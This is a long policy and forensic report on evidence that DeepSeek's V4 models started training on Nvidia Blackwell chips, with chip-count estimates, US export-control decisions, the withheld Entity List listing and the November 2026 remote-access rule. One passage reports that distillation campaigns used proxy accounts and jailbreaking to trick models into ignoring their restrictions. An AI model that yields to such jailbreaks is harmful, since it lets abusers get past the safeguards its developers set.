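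The same test was inconclusive for V4-Pro. DePue considers AMD chips very unlikely because DeepSeek would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way. This argument is somewhat weaker for V4-Pro than for a model with 148 cores, because a full MI300X has 304 units, and a cluster that ran each chip as two equal halves would have exactly 152 in each. But nobody has presented any other evidence that DeepSeek had a large AMD cluster. AMD chips would hardly be a better explanation for DeepSeek either, since the US also restricts exports of the MI300X to China.

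DeepSeek therefore almost certainly created V4-Flash's starting weights on B200 or B300 chips, and very likely created V4-Pro's on GB200 or GB300 chips.

### From starting weights to training

A developer could create the starting weights on one machine and train the model on another. V4-Flash has 284 billion weights, according to NVIDIA, which take up about 570 gigabytes at two bytes each. A single server with eight B200s has more than enough memory for them. In principle, the trace in V4-Flash could have come from one such server, and DeepSeek could have trained the model on Hopper or Huawei chips.

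Developers usually create the initial weights on the cluster that will train the model. Creating them on a Blackwell server and then moving them to another type of chip would take extra work for no obvious benefit. Training on Blackwell chips is the more natural explanation, but the evidence for it is indirect.

For the same reason, the method cannot detect a later change of chips. Most of the weights in Kimi K2.7-Code, which Moonshot released six weeks before K3, have the Hopper pattern, but a small part matches the B200 or B300. Moonshot had apparently added new weights to an old model on a newer machine. If it had only continued training the old weights there, DePue would have found only the Hopper pattern. DeepSeek's R1 started from V3's weights, so it would match Hopper regardless of which chips DeepSeek used for R1's reinforcement learning.

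The method also doesn't help with the older dispute over H100s, because H800s, H100 SXMs and H200s all have 132 cores and leave the same pattern. V3's weights are consistent with DeepSeek's statement that it used H800s, but they would show the same pattern if it had secretly used H100s.

### Estimating the number of chips

The weights contain no record of how many chips DeepSeek used. DePue estimated the number from the amount of calculation that training requires:

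chips = (6 × active parameters × training tokens) ÷ (operations per second per chip × 35% × length of the run in seconds)

"Parameters" is another word for weights. DeepSeek's models use only a fraction of their parameters, called the active parameters, for any one token. Each active parameter requires about six arithmetic operations per token, two to produce the model's prediction and four to work out the correction. The 35% allows for the time chips spend waiting for data or for each other.

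V3 makes a good test, because DeepSeek published the figures. It has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.29 × 10²⁴ operations

An H800 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, or 346 trillion at 35% utilisation. Dividing the total by 346 trillion gives 9.5 billion chip-seconds, which is 2.64 million GPU hours. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million for pre-training, so the formula is off by about 1%. A cluster of 2,048 chips would take 54 days to complete 2.64 million GPU hours, and DeepSeek reported just under two months. DePue's estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3 corresponds to a run of 44 to 55 days.

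The close agreement is partly luck. The 35% figure gives the right answer when combined with the H800's 16-bit speed, but DeepSeek did most of V3's calculations at 8-bit precision, at which the chip is twice as fast, so it used only about 17% of the available speed. DeepSeek may have used its Blackwell chips more or less efficiently than the calculation assumes.

V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, according to *The Gap Closes Again*. The formula gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about three times V3's total. A GB200 chip is about two and a half times as fast as an H800 at 16-bit precision, so the training would take about 3.1 million GB200 hours. A two-month run would need about 2,100 chips and a three-month run about 1,400. DePue's best estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 chips is close to the two-month figure.

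| Model | Best estimate | Range | Cost of the chips at the best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 1,000 to 1,500 | 250 to 4,500 | $70 million to $105 million |
| V4-Pro | 2,000 to 2,500 | 750 to 6,000 | $140 million to $175 million |

The costs assume DePue's price of about $70,000 per chip, which he derived from a Wall Street Journal report on a project for ByteDance in Malaysia. They apply only if DeepSeek bought the chips. If it rented them at an assumed $4 per chip-hour, V4-Pro's 3.1 million chip-hours would have cost about $12 million.

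These numbers are rough, as DePue acknowledges. Four days after the report came out, Antipov gave its estimate for V4-Pro as about 3,000 chips, which is higher than the top of the current best estimate. The numbers also assume that DeepSeek trained each model on the type of chip that created its starting weights. If it did, V4-Flash and V4-Pro together needed between 3,000 and 4,000 Blackwell chips, unless DeepSeek used some chips for both. That total fits well with the "several thousand" smuggled chips The Information had reported in December 2025, but the ranges are so wide that many other figures would have fit too.

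### Why the weights cannot show where the chips were

The arrangement of the starting weights depends on the seed, the software and the number of threads. None of these changes with the chip's location or owner, so a B300 performs the same calculation in Inner Mongolia as in Malaysia. Whether anyone violated export controls depends on where the chips were and how DeepSeek got access to them, and Unemployment Labs acknowledges that its findings do not establish any of this.

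| How DeepSeek might have used Blackwell chips | Pattern in the weights | Position under US rules when V4 was trained |
|---|---|---|
| In its own data centre in China | 148 or 152 cores | Somebody exported the chips without the required licence |
| Rented from a Chinese cloud company with chips in China | The same | The same, though DeepSeek may not have known |
| In a data centre abroad that DeepSeek owned | The same | The supplier needed a licence, because DeepSeek has its headquarters in China |
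| Rented from a foreign operator abroad | The same | Ordinarily lawful |

The November 2026 rule on remote access came too late to change this, seven months after V4's release.

DePue's findings should nevertheless make smuggling seem more likely. Suppose that before November somebody thought there was a 40% chance that DeepSeek had used no Blackwell chips for V4, a 30% chance that it had used smuggled ones and a 30% chance that it had rented them abroad. If the weights rule out the first possibility, the other two rise to 50% each, which leaves smuggling no more likely than renting.

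Smuggling and remote access are both large enough to have supplied DeepSeek. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI, cited by Owen, estimates that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025, which would make plenty available to rent.

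Trade statistics suggest that the smuggling route is also very large. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) found in *No Red Flags* that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records in exports to China. China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it ships them, so servers that pass through a third country appear only in the Chinese figures. The category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China, but Nanos and colleagues calculated an average price of $350,000 to $450,000 for servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia, far too much for ordinary ones. None of these figures is specific to DeepSeek.

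Nvidia sells GB200 and GB300 chips mainly in racks of 72, and The Information's sources had said that smugglers preferred eight-chip servers. In DePue's results, V4-Flash, with its 148 cores, fits that account. V4-Pro fits it less well, because 2,000 to 2,500 chips would fill about 28 to 35 racks. This suggests that DeepSeek rented the chips for V4-Pro, but the evidence is weak because at least one 72-chip rack did reach Shanghai.

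One company might use both routes. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, claimed that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and had also used GB300s in Thailand, Tom's Hardware reported. DePue's analysis of Moonshot's Kimi K3 points to the GB200 or GB300, which supports Kratsios on the type of chip, but it cannot show whether Moonshot used the servers it had allegedly acquired, the chips in Thailand or both.

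### Reception

Much of the coverage went further than the evidence. Barmann (2026) put the training claim in the headline, *Leading Chinese AI Models Were Trained on Nvidia Chips*, and Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* said there was strong evidence that developers had used Blackwell chips for training. TechCrunch also wrote that the companies had trained their models on restricted chips. But it added that they might not have done all the training on Nvidia hardware, and that the chips could have been in an offshore data centre, according to the Ukrainian version of its article by Сизов (2026), *Заборонені чіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї*.

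DePue's wording contributed to this. The heading of his main table refers only to the chip each model "was started on", but his first finding is that six models "read as Blackwell-trained".

DePue published his test code and samples of the weights so that others could repeat part of the work. When Antipov wrote about the report on 16 November, nobody had independently confirmed all of its conclusions. The test on V4-Flash is the easiest part to repeat because it requires only the published samples, the recovered seed and a B300, which cloud companies rent by the hour. The full search would need far more computing power.

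### Pressure from evidence that others can check

The February official alleged a great deal, including the region where the chips were, but offered no evidence. DePue claimed much less, and others can test his claim by running the code on a B300. His past employment by one of DeepSeek's accusers could be a reasonable ground for distrusting an unsupported allegation, but it matters less here because his motives would have no bearing on the result if a researcher in Beijing ran the code and got the same 461 rows.

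This makes a flat denial harder. DeepSeek could dismiss the official's statement as an anonymous smear, but to deny using Blackwell chips for V4-Flash at all, it would have to explain why a B300 reproduces the model's starting weights bit for bit. It also can't withdraw the evidence, because many people have already downloaded V4. However, DePue's claim is easier to answer honestly. If DeepSeek rented the chips abroad, it could name the operator and show the contract, which would settle the legal question in its favour.

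Governments that distrust American officials can also check the result themselves. They can no longer easily claim there is no public evidence of DeepSeek using Blackwell chips. But unlike the serial number of the Shanghai rack, a core count gives investigators no seller, shipment or data centre to pursue.

The official had predicted in February that DeepSeek would remove the technical indicators of American chips, but this one evidently remained when DeepSeek released V4 two months later. DeepSeek may not have known about the trace, or may have seen no reason to hide chips it had rented lawfully. The official may also have been wrong about DeepSeek's plans.

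Other developers now know about the trace and could easily avoid it. A company could create the starting weights on an ordinary processor or an old chip and copy them to the training cluster. It could choose a long random seed, which would make a search like DePue's millions of times larger. Deleting the unused vocabulary entries before publication would remove the clearest traces, though the faint ones in the trained weights would remain. A company could also stop publishing its weights, leaving outsiders nothing to analyse.

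A developer could even fake the pattern of another chip, because the arrangement depends on the number of threads. DePue showed that an AMD chip can imitate a Blackwell one. An engineer with Blackwell chips could write a short program that fills the weights as 270,336 threads would, and the model would look as if it had started on Hopper. This possibility does little to weaken the evidence on V4, since DeepSeek released the model seven months before DePue described the method and had no reason to fake a Blackwell pattern. For models that developers begin to train after November 2026, a Hopper pattern, or no pattern, will be much weaker evidence about the chips they used.

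## The blacklisting that was approved and withheld

In 2025, at least ten months before DePue published his analysis, a committee of US officials approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. The Commerce Department did not publish the listings. Reuters revealed this on 16 June 2026 in *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*, citing two people familiar with the matter, and reported that the Trump administration was trying to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

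### How the government decides on a listing

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. Its members come from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury. To add a company under the export regulations, they need reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that it is acting against US national security or foreign policy, or that there is a significant risk it will. Adding a company takes a majority vote, but removing one takes a unanimous vote.

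When BIS listed seven Southeast Asian companies in November 2026, it cited a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips but did not say that any had done so, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

The committee's approval does not bind exporters until BIS publishes it as a rule. Publication normally follows approval (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*), but this time it did not. Several people told Reuters that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had tried since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese parties. BIS did not directly answer questions about the delay.

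The delay is weak evidence about the strength of the case against DeepSeek, because BIS had stopped listing any companies. By July 2026 it had added none since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to CSIS figures quoted by S&P Global (2026). One of Reuters' sources said at least 75 Chinese companies in chip production, chip-making equipment and AI were among those awaiting listing. Officials had also identified dozens of companies that sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities, but had not listed them.

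BIS could act quickly by sending a company a letter. In June 2026 the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic that any foreign person would need a licence to use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kessler told a House committee the following month that such letters do not necessarily need the other departments' approval. BIS can also use them to tell a supplier privately that a particular customer requires a licence. It might therefore have restricted sales to DeepSeek by letter, even though the company was not on the public list.

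### The reported grounds

Reuters did not report what evidence the committee had considered, but it mentioned the State Department official's June 2025 claims about military support and shell companies, and the complaints Anthropic and OpenAI made in February 2026. Those complaints came too late to influence a decision made in 2025, although OpenAI had been complaining privately since R1's release.

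Some coverage, including the headline of Collins (2026), *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*, treated the official's claims as the committee's reasons. The State Department has a seat on the committee, so the official may well have been describing the case the department made there. But the committee could also have relied on classified evidence about chips, or on DeepSeek's general importance to Chinese AI.

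Congress seems to have known little about the decision. In April 2026, the House Select Committee on the CCP, which had also issued *DeepSeek Unmasked*, published a report asking Congress to make BIS evaluate DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for listing. Other officials had evaluated DeepSeek and approved its listing months earlier. The lawmakers either did not know this or chose not to mention it.

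### What a listing would have changed

DeepSeek already could not lawfully buy Blackwell chips, so a listing would mainly have affected weaker chips that were still available. By 2026 exporters could apply to sell H200s to China, and could sell less powerful Nvidia chips such as the L20 and L2 without a licence. A listing would probably have cut off DeepSeek's access to all of these.

Restrictions on a listed company can also go well beyond AI chips. The November 2026 listings covered every item subject to US export rules, including ordinary servers, software and technical information. If DeepSeek's listing had been equally broad, Nvidia's engineers would have needed a licence to share controlled technology with the company. They had apparently shared such technology freely in 2024.

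A listing would have left other routes open.

| DeepSeek's activity | Effect of an Entity List entry |
|---|---|
| Buying H200s, L20s or ordinary American servers | Licence required and probably refused |
| Receiving controlled technical help from Nvidia | Licence required and probably refused |
| Buying smuggled Blackwell chips | Already illegal for the supplier |
| Renting chips in a foreign data centre | Ordinarily still lawful until the rule of November 2026 |
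| Querying Claude or ChatGPT through false accounts | Little practical effect, since the accounts hide the customer |
| Publishing weights for Americans to download | None |

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule in September 2025 extending restrictions on listed companies to affiliates they own, but suspended it that November. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, the listing would also not have automatically covered a separately incorporated DeepSeek subsidiary.

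The developer Zhipu is a partial comparison, because BIS listed it in January 2025. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic still counted Zhipu among the companies distilling Claude. The listing may have made chips harder for Zhipu to get, but it evidently did not stop the company from developing models or, if Anthropic is right, from distilling American ones.

A listing also warns suppliers who may not know what a customer does. For this reason, one of Reuters' sources thought it was more important to list obscure companies, such as suppliers of parts for Russian drones, than famous ones. Few American exporters needed a warning about DeepSeek in 2026, so the intermediaries who sold Nvidia chips to universities were probably more useful targets. BIS held back from listing them too.

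### The White House memo and Congress

While the listing remained secret, the government publicly took up the developers' complaint about distillation. The Select Committee held a hearing on Chinese AI on 16 April 2026, for which Mahmood submitted his testimony about R1. The committee published its new report at about the same time. A week after the hearing, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, released a memo accusing foreign actors, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

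Kratsios wrote that the campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions). The account number resembles Anthropic's figure of 24,000, published two months earlier, and may not have been separate evidence. But Kratsios signed the memo, unlike the official who had spoken to Reuters about Blackwell chips in February, so the accusation came openly from the White House.

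According to ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, his plan was for the White House to share information about distillation attempts with American developers, help them coordinate, and work with them on best practices. These measures could make distillation harder but did not punish anyone. The administration was also exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable, but did not say what they might be. It was then preparing for Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

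The House Select Committee on the CCP wanted much harsher treatment and recommended that the State Department refer suitable distillation cases to prosecutors under the Economic Espionage Act and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Neither law fits distillation easily. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors would have to show that the distillers took a trade secret and meant to benefit a foreign government, but a model's answers are hard to call secret when developers sell them to anyone who pays. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes unauthorised access, which might cover stolen logins but probably not a mere breach of a provider's terms.

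The lawmakers were more careful about the law than they had been in April 2025, when they called DeepSeek's techniques "unlawful". They now said they used "steal" in a "broader strategic sense" that included conduct existing law doesn't clearly cover. To fill that gap, they asked Congress to treat adversarial distillation as a controlled transfer of technology. Their definition would apply if a developer evaded access controls, used fraudulent credentials, or broke terms that forbid training a competing model on the outputs. The last condition could bring a start-up under the export rules for the practice Lambert calls an industry standard, even if it used its real name and paid for access.

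The committee also endorsed six bills, none of which it described as dealing with distillation.

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Require licences for advanced AI chips going to countries of concern |
| SCALE Act | Tie limits on chip exports to what China can produce itself |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let BIS control cloud access in the same way as exports |
| Chip Security Act | Require security mechanisms that can detect diverted chips |
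| STOP Shells Act | Extend controls to subsidiaries that blacklisted companies majority-own |
| MATCH Act | Restrict key chip-making equipment across the whole of China |

In mid-November Moolenaar was still asking Congress to pass export-control legislation. BIS introduced its remote-access rule without waiting for the bill on the subject. Congress does not appear to have passed any law on distillation by early December. The executive branch also had no comprehensive policy on distillation as of mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

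### The sanctions threat of July 2026

The US threatened sanctions after Kratsios's claims in July about Moonshot's GB300 chips. By 27 July Beijing was publicly objecting, as the headline of China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) indicates.

Treasury sanctions could have gone further than the Entity List. The Treasury can freeze a company's assets and bar Americans from all dealings with it, and DeepSeek would have lost its American API customers. But Kratsios's accusations that month concerned Moonshot, so the threat to DeepSeek was at most indirect.

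As of 5 December 2026, the United States had not announced any sanctions on DeepSeek or indictment of it, and the company was still not on the Entity List. The seven companies that BIS added to the list on 23 November were in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, as 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026) reported.

### Bans on government use

The only federal measure aimed at DeepSeek by name was a Department of Homeland Security order requiring civilian agencies to stop buying its products immediately and to remove those they had. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) describes the order as also covering other companies' products developed using DeepSeek's models. That may be its most important provision, because a contractor could have built a tool on the published weights without dealing with DeepSeek.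 Agencies can request exceptions, and the order does not cover national security systems.

The order rests on a 2018 law that lets a federal council review a supplier and recommend its exclusion. *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (Inside Government Contracts, 2025) explains that the council can use non-public information and that a supplier has limited means of challenging the result. Homeland Security did not specify the threats behind its decision, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026). *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies* (Gonzalez, 2026) mentions the ban alongside the distillation complaints, but it is not known whether the complaints influenced the ban, and fears about user data would have been reason enough for it.

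States had acted much earlier. By mid-February 2025, less than a month after R1's release, the executive branches of Texas, New York and Virginia had restricted DeepSeek, and legislators in Georgia and Kansas had introduced bills to keep it off state devices, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). A US Senate bill, S. 765, would have required federal agencies to remove the app and given the White House budget office 60 days to write the standards, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. Homeland Security eventually achieved much the same result for civilian agencies under the 2018 law.

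These bans were the easiest penalty to impose because a government can choose its own software without proving that the supplier did anything wrong. They also did little harm to DeepSeek, which gives its models away and so did not depend on sales to American agencies. Private users could continue as before.

Even so, the government did not make the federal order public until 19 October, although it is dated 24 July, in the middle of the dispute over sanctions. EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026) pointed out the delay. Agencies could begin removing the software in the meantime, but the order could not serve as a public signal to DeepSeek until October.

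### Leverage or habit

Withholding the listing may help the government in negotiations, because it can no longer threaten to blacklist DeepSeek once it has done so. Or DeepSeek may have learned that it could ignore accusations, because a series of them had brought no penalties. The dates help to test both interpretations.

| Date | American action | Dealings with Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| October to November 2025 | BIS makes its last listings for at least nine months and suspends the affiliates rule | Trump and Xi agree a trade truce |
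| April 2026 | Kratsios releases his memo | Trump is due in Beijing in May |
| June 2026 | Reuters reveals the withheld listing | China restricts exports to ten American companies |
| July 2026 | The US threatens sanctions; Homeland Security issues its order but does not publish it | Beijing warns against sanctions |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek remains unlisted | Trade talks on 20 to 23 September contribute to a leaders' meeting |
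| October 2026 | Homeland Security publishes its order | Another leaders' meeting is due in November |
| November 2026 | BIS lists seven Southeast Asian companies and extends the affiliates suspension | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

The administration had still not published the listing a month after the planned Beijing visit, nor after the September meeting, and there is no public sign that China offered anything on distillation or smuggling in return. This suggests the administration was not saving the listing for one particular summit, because it would then probably have traded it away or used it afterwards. The listing was also secret for the first months of 2026, and it could not work as a threat unless Beijing knew about it, though American officials may have mentioned it privately.

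The dates fit the trade truce better than any single summit. BIS stopped listing companies at about the time Trump and Xi reached the truce, and both governments later extended parts of it together. On 9 November 2026 China announced another two-month suspension of its measures against 11 American companies, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026). The extension runs to about 10 January 2027, when the American suspension of the affiliates rule also ends.

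The administration had good reason to expect retaliation. In June 2026 it added Chinese companies to a separate list of firms it links to the Chinese military. China then banned exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to ten American companies, including the rare-earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson who described the ban as a response to the American move. Publishing more than 100 Entity List entries at once could have provoked a much harsher response, so it seems more likely that the administration withheld them out of fear of retaliation than that it planned to use DeepSeek as a bargaining chip.

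DeepSeek's alleged conduct gives some support to the other interpretation. Anthropic named the company in February, Kratsios released his memo in April, and Reuters revealed in June that Washington had shelved the listing. Yet the July traffic that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek was far above the February total. The increase is consistent with DeepSeek no longer fearing punishment, but better detection or a greater need for data could also explain it. Zhipu's case also suggests that a listing might not have deterred DeepSeek from distilling.

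How much DeepSeek should have learned from the lack of penalties depends on why it thought there were none. Suppose it first put the chance that Washington was serious at 50%, and thought a serious government would have a 50% chance of penalizing it after each major accusation. After three accusations without a penalty, it should have lowered the chance that Washington was serious to about 11%. But once Reuters reported that officials had approved the listing and withheld it to protect relations with Beijing, the lack of penalties was much weaker evidence about their resolve, and DeepSeek had reason to watch the trade talks more closely than the accusations.

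The Select Committee had been more pessimistic in April, writing that "deterrence is failing" and that many violators expected nothing worse than delay, negotiation or a manageable fine. It was discussing chip smuggling and other thefts as well as distillation. In December 2026 DeepSeek still faced the threat of blacklisting, since the committee of officials had already approved the listing and BIS needed only to publish it. If the truce lapsed in January, BIS could add DeepSeek to the Entity List without any new accusation.

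## US chip rules and prosecutions, 2025 to 2026

While BIS held off on listing DeepSeek, the US government repeatedly changed the chip rules for all Chinese companies. It restricted the H20 in April 2025, began to allow it again that summer, moved toward allowing the stronger H200 in December, and restricted the renting of chips abroad in November 2026. Accusations against DeepSeek preceded both the loosening and the tightening changes, so timing alone is weak evidence that the accusations caused any of them.

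### The H20 restriction and its reversal

The US government required a licence for the H20 less than three months after DeepSeek released R1. Nvidia told investors that the official reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and did not mention DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's success may still have contributed. The H20 is much weaker than the H100 for training but well suited to running a finished model. This strength matters more for reasoning models because their answers are long. After R1, officials had a clear example of a Chinese company that could build such a model and serve it on H20s.

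The smuggling accusations explain the H20 restrictions less well. If DeepSeek had trained on smuggled H100s, the obvious remedy was to catch the smugglers. Restricting a weaker chip that Nvidia sold openly would have done little to stop them. The case for restricting the H20 was based on what Chinese developers could do with legal chips, which DeepSeek had described in its own technical report.

In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to grant H20 export licences after all. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a trade deal over Chinese magnets. Weeks earlier, a State Department official had told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and trying to evade export controls, but this accusation evidently did not outweigh the trade deal. In August President Trump asked for 15% of the revenue from the sales.

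### The H200 decision

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to China, with a 25% share for the US government. The Information published its report on smuggled Blackwell chips two days later, so the report cannot have affected his announcement. It could have affected the terms, which the Bureau of Industry and Security set out five weeks later in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

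To protect American customers, the terms bar exports that would delay orders from buyers in the United States or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve them, according to the text in the Federal Register. The company in China that finally receives the chips must check its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. The laboratory that tests the chips in the United States must be free of Chinese control, but Pillsbury, a law firm, notes that it may test a sample from each batch instead of every chip. The testing also helps the government collect its share, because the chips come from Taiwan and must enter the United States before they go to China, which allows the government to charge an import duty.

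These terms might not have kept H200s from DeepSeek. As an example of an unauthorised party, BIS gives one restricted under the part of the export rules that contains the Entity List, and it had not put DeepSeek on that list. A Chinese cloud company with licensed H200s might therefore have been able to rent them to DeepSeek, unless BIS wrote a stricter condition into the company's licence.

The terms also cover what happens to the H200s after export and don't address whether the buyer already has smuggled chips. If officials had wanted to respond to The Information's report, they could have required buyers to disclose their existing hardware. The remote-access check may be partly a response to the accusations, but officials had many other reasons to worry about who would use the chips.

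Few H200s reached China at first. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 had entered the mainland by November 2026.

### The gap for Chinese companies' foreign offices

On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed, without writing a new rule, that exporters still needed a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign offices. According to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026), exporters had become unsure whether this requirement still applied after BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. That rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in its last days, had restated the older requirement.

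The confusion had lasted a year, and nobody knew how many chips had gone to Chinese companies' foreign offices in that time. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they had already received.

The guidance was relevant to DeepSeek because the State Department official had accused it of trying to use shell companies in Southeast Asia. But shell companies are used to hide their owners, and a clearer rule about Chinese buyers doesn't help an exporter who doesn't know that a buyer is Chinese. BIS also left DeepSeek a simpler option, since it could still rent chips from a genuinely foreign operator.

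### The rule of November 2026

BIS restricted that route in an interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, before the public had commented on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies to companies whose headquarters, or whose parent's headquarters, are in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. (It uses the term "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence, as a presidential order requires.)

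The rule controls the chips, not the rental of computing power. BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if the sender knows that the data centre will give Chinese companies a significant amount of computing power. BIS will consider applications case by case. If a data centre starts serving Chinese customers on that scale after receiving its chips, the owner or operator must obtain the licence.

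"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS calculates this by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the values it processes. An H800 has roughly 15,800 units at 16-bit precision, so the limit is about 760 H800s, or about 300 of the much faster GB200s.

| DeepSeek model | Chips | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
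| V3 | 2,048 H800s, as DeepSeek reported | About 2.7 |
| V4-Pro | 2,000 to 2,500 GB200s, DePue's estimate from the weights | About 6.7 to 8.3 |

If DeepSeek rented the chips for V4-Pro abroad, a similar project would now need a licence. With only 300 GB200s, the training would take about 14 months. DeepSeek could not easily avoid the limit by spreading the work over several sites, because BIS adds together the computing power of data centres that share resources through a network, according to Morrison Foerster. A company could still rent small amounts from unconnected operators, but this would be much more useful for serving customers than for training one large model.

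Companies that run recommendation systems for online shops or social media are exempt. The exemption would not cover DeepSeek's language models. However, the same chips can run both kinds of software, so BIS will need a way to check how customers use them.

The rule also requires licences for all shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the government receives monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, but it would still need a separate one to rent large amounts of computing power to a Chinese developer.

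BIS also threatened to impose import restrictions and new licence requirements on governments that tolerate evasion, and to lower their status in the export-control system. It formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and made it harder for chip designers in the five countries to show manufacturers that their products fall outside the controls.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 | BIS releases the rule |
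| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| 19 December 2026 | A 30-day allowance for certain shipments already on their way ends |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | The 90 days for data centres already serving Chinese customers above the limit run out |

Data centres that miss the February deadline "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to operators that plan to expand, because they will need more Nvidia chips, but less so to those that don't. BIS also cannot easily find out whom a foreign data centre serves unless the operator cooperates.

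Suppliers reacted before most of these dates. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean report that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Banks had paused loans for related projects, and some operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. The rule may therefore have reduced the supply of rented chips well before BIS refused any licences.

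### Megaspeed, Jensen Huang and the timing

The US government was dealing with a scandal at Nvidia the week the rule came out. That explains the timing much better than DePue's evidence, published four days before the rule, that V4 had started on Blackwell chips.

The Singapore company Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, which was generally legal. US officials suspect that some of its chips also ended up in China, but Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling, according to Grunewald.

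Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then issued the remote-access rule. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

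The government skipped the usual period for advance notice and comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), and this haste also suggests that the scandal mattered. Two of the five countries, Singapore and Malaysia, were central to Megaspeed's business.

However, the rule's main idea predated the scandal, and the government is unlikely to have drafted 132 pages on cloud computing from scratch in a week. The House committee had recommended controls on remote access in *DeepSeek Unmasked* in April 2025. *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) reported on 31 August 2026, more than two months before the scandal, that the government was considering such controls. Wiley's lawyers called the rule "long-awaited". The scandal probably determined when the government acted and which department took charge,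 and it may have influenced the choice of countries.

Accusations against DeepSeek and other companies contributed to that idea. In July Kratsios had accused Moonshot of using GB300 chips in Thailand, one of the five countries. Alibaba was a known customer of Megaspeed. BIS names none of these companies in the rule's summary or statement of purpose. It lists "algorithmic theft", which might refer to distillation, among the possible uses of advanced AI that worry it, along with weapons, espionage and disinformation.

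DePue's analysis came four days before the rule, too late to have shaped its text. It did give the government a stronger argument for the rule, because the lawful explanation for his findings is that DeepSeek rented Blackwell chips abroad, which is the practice the rule restricted.

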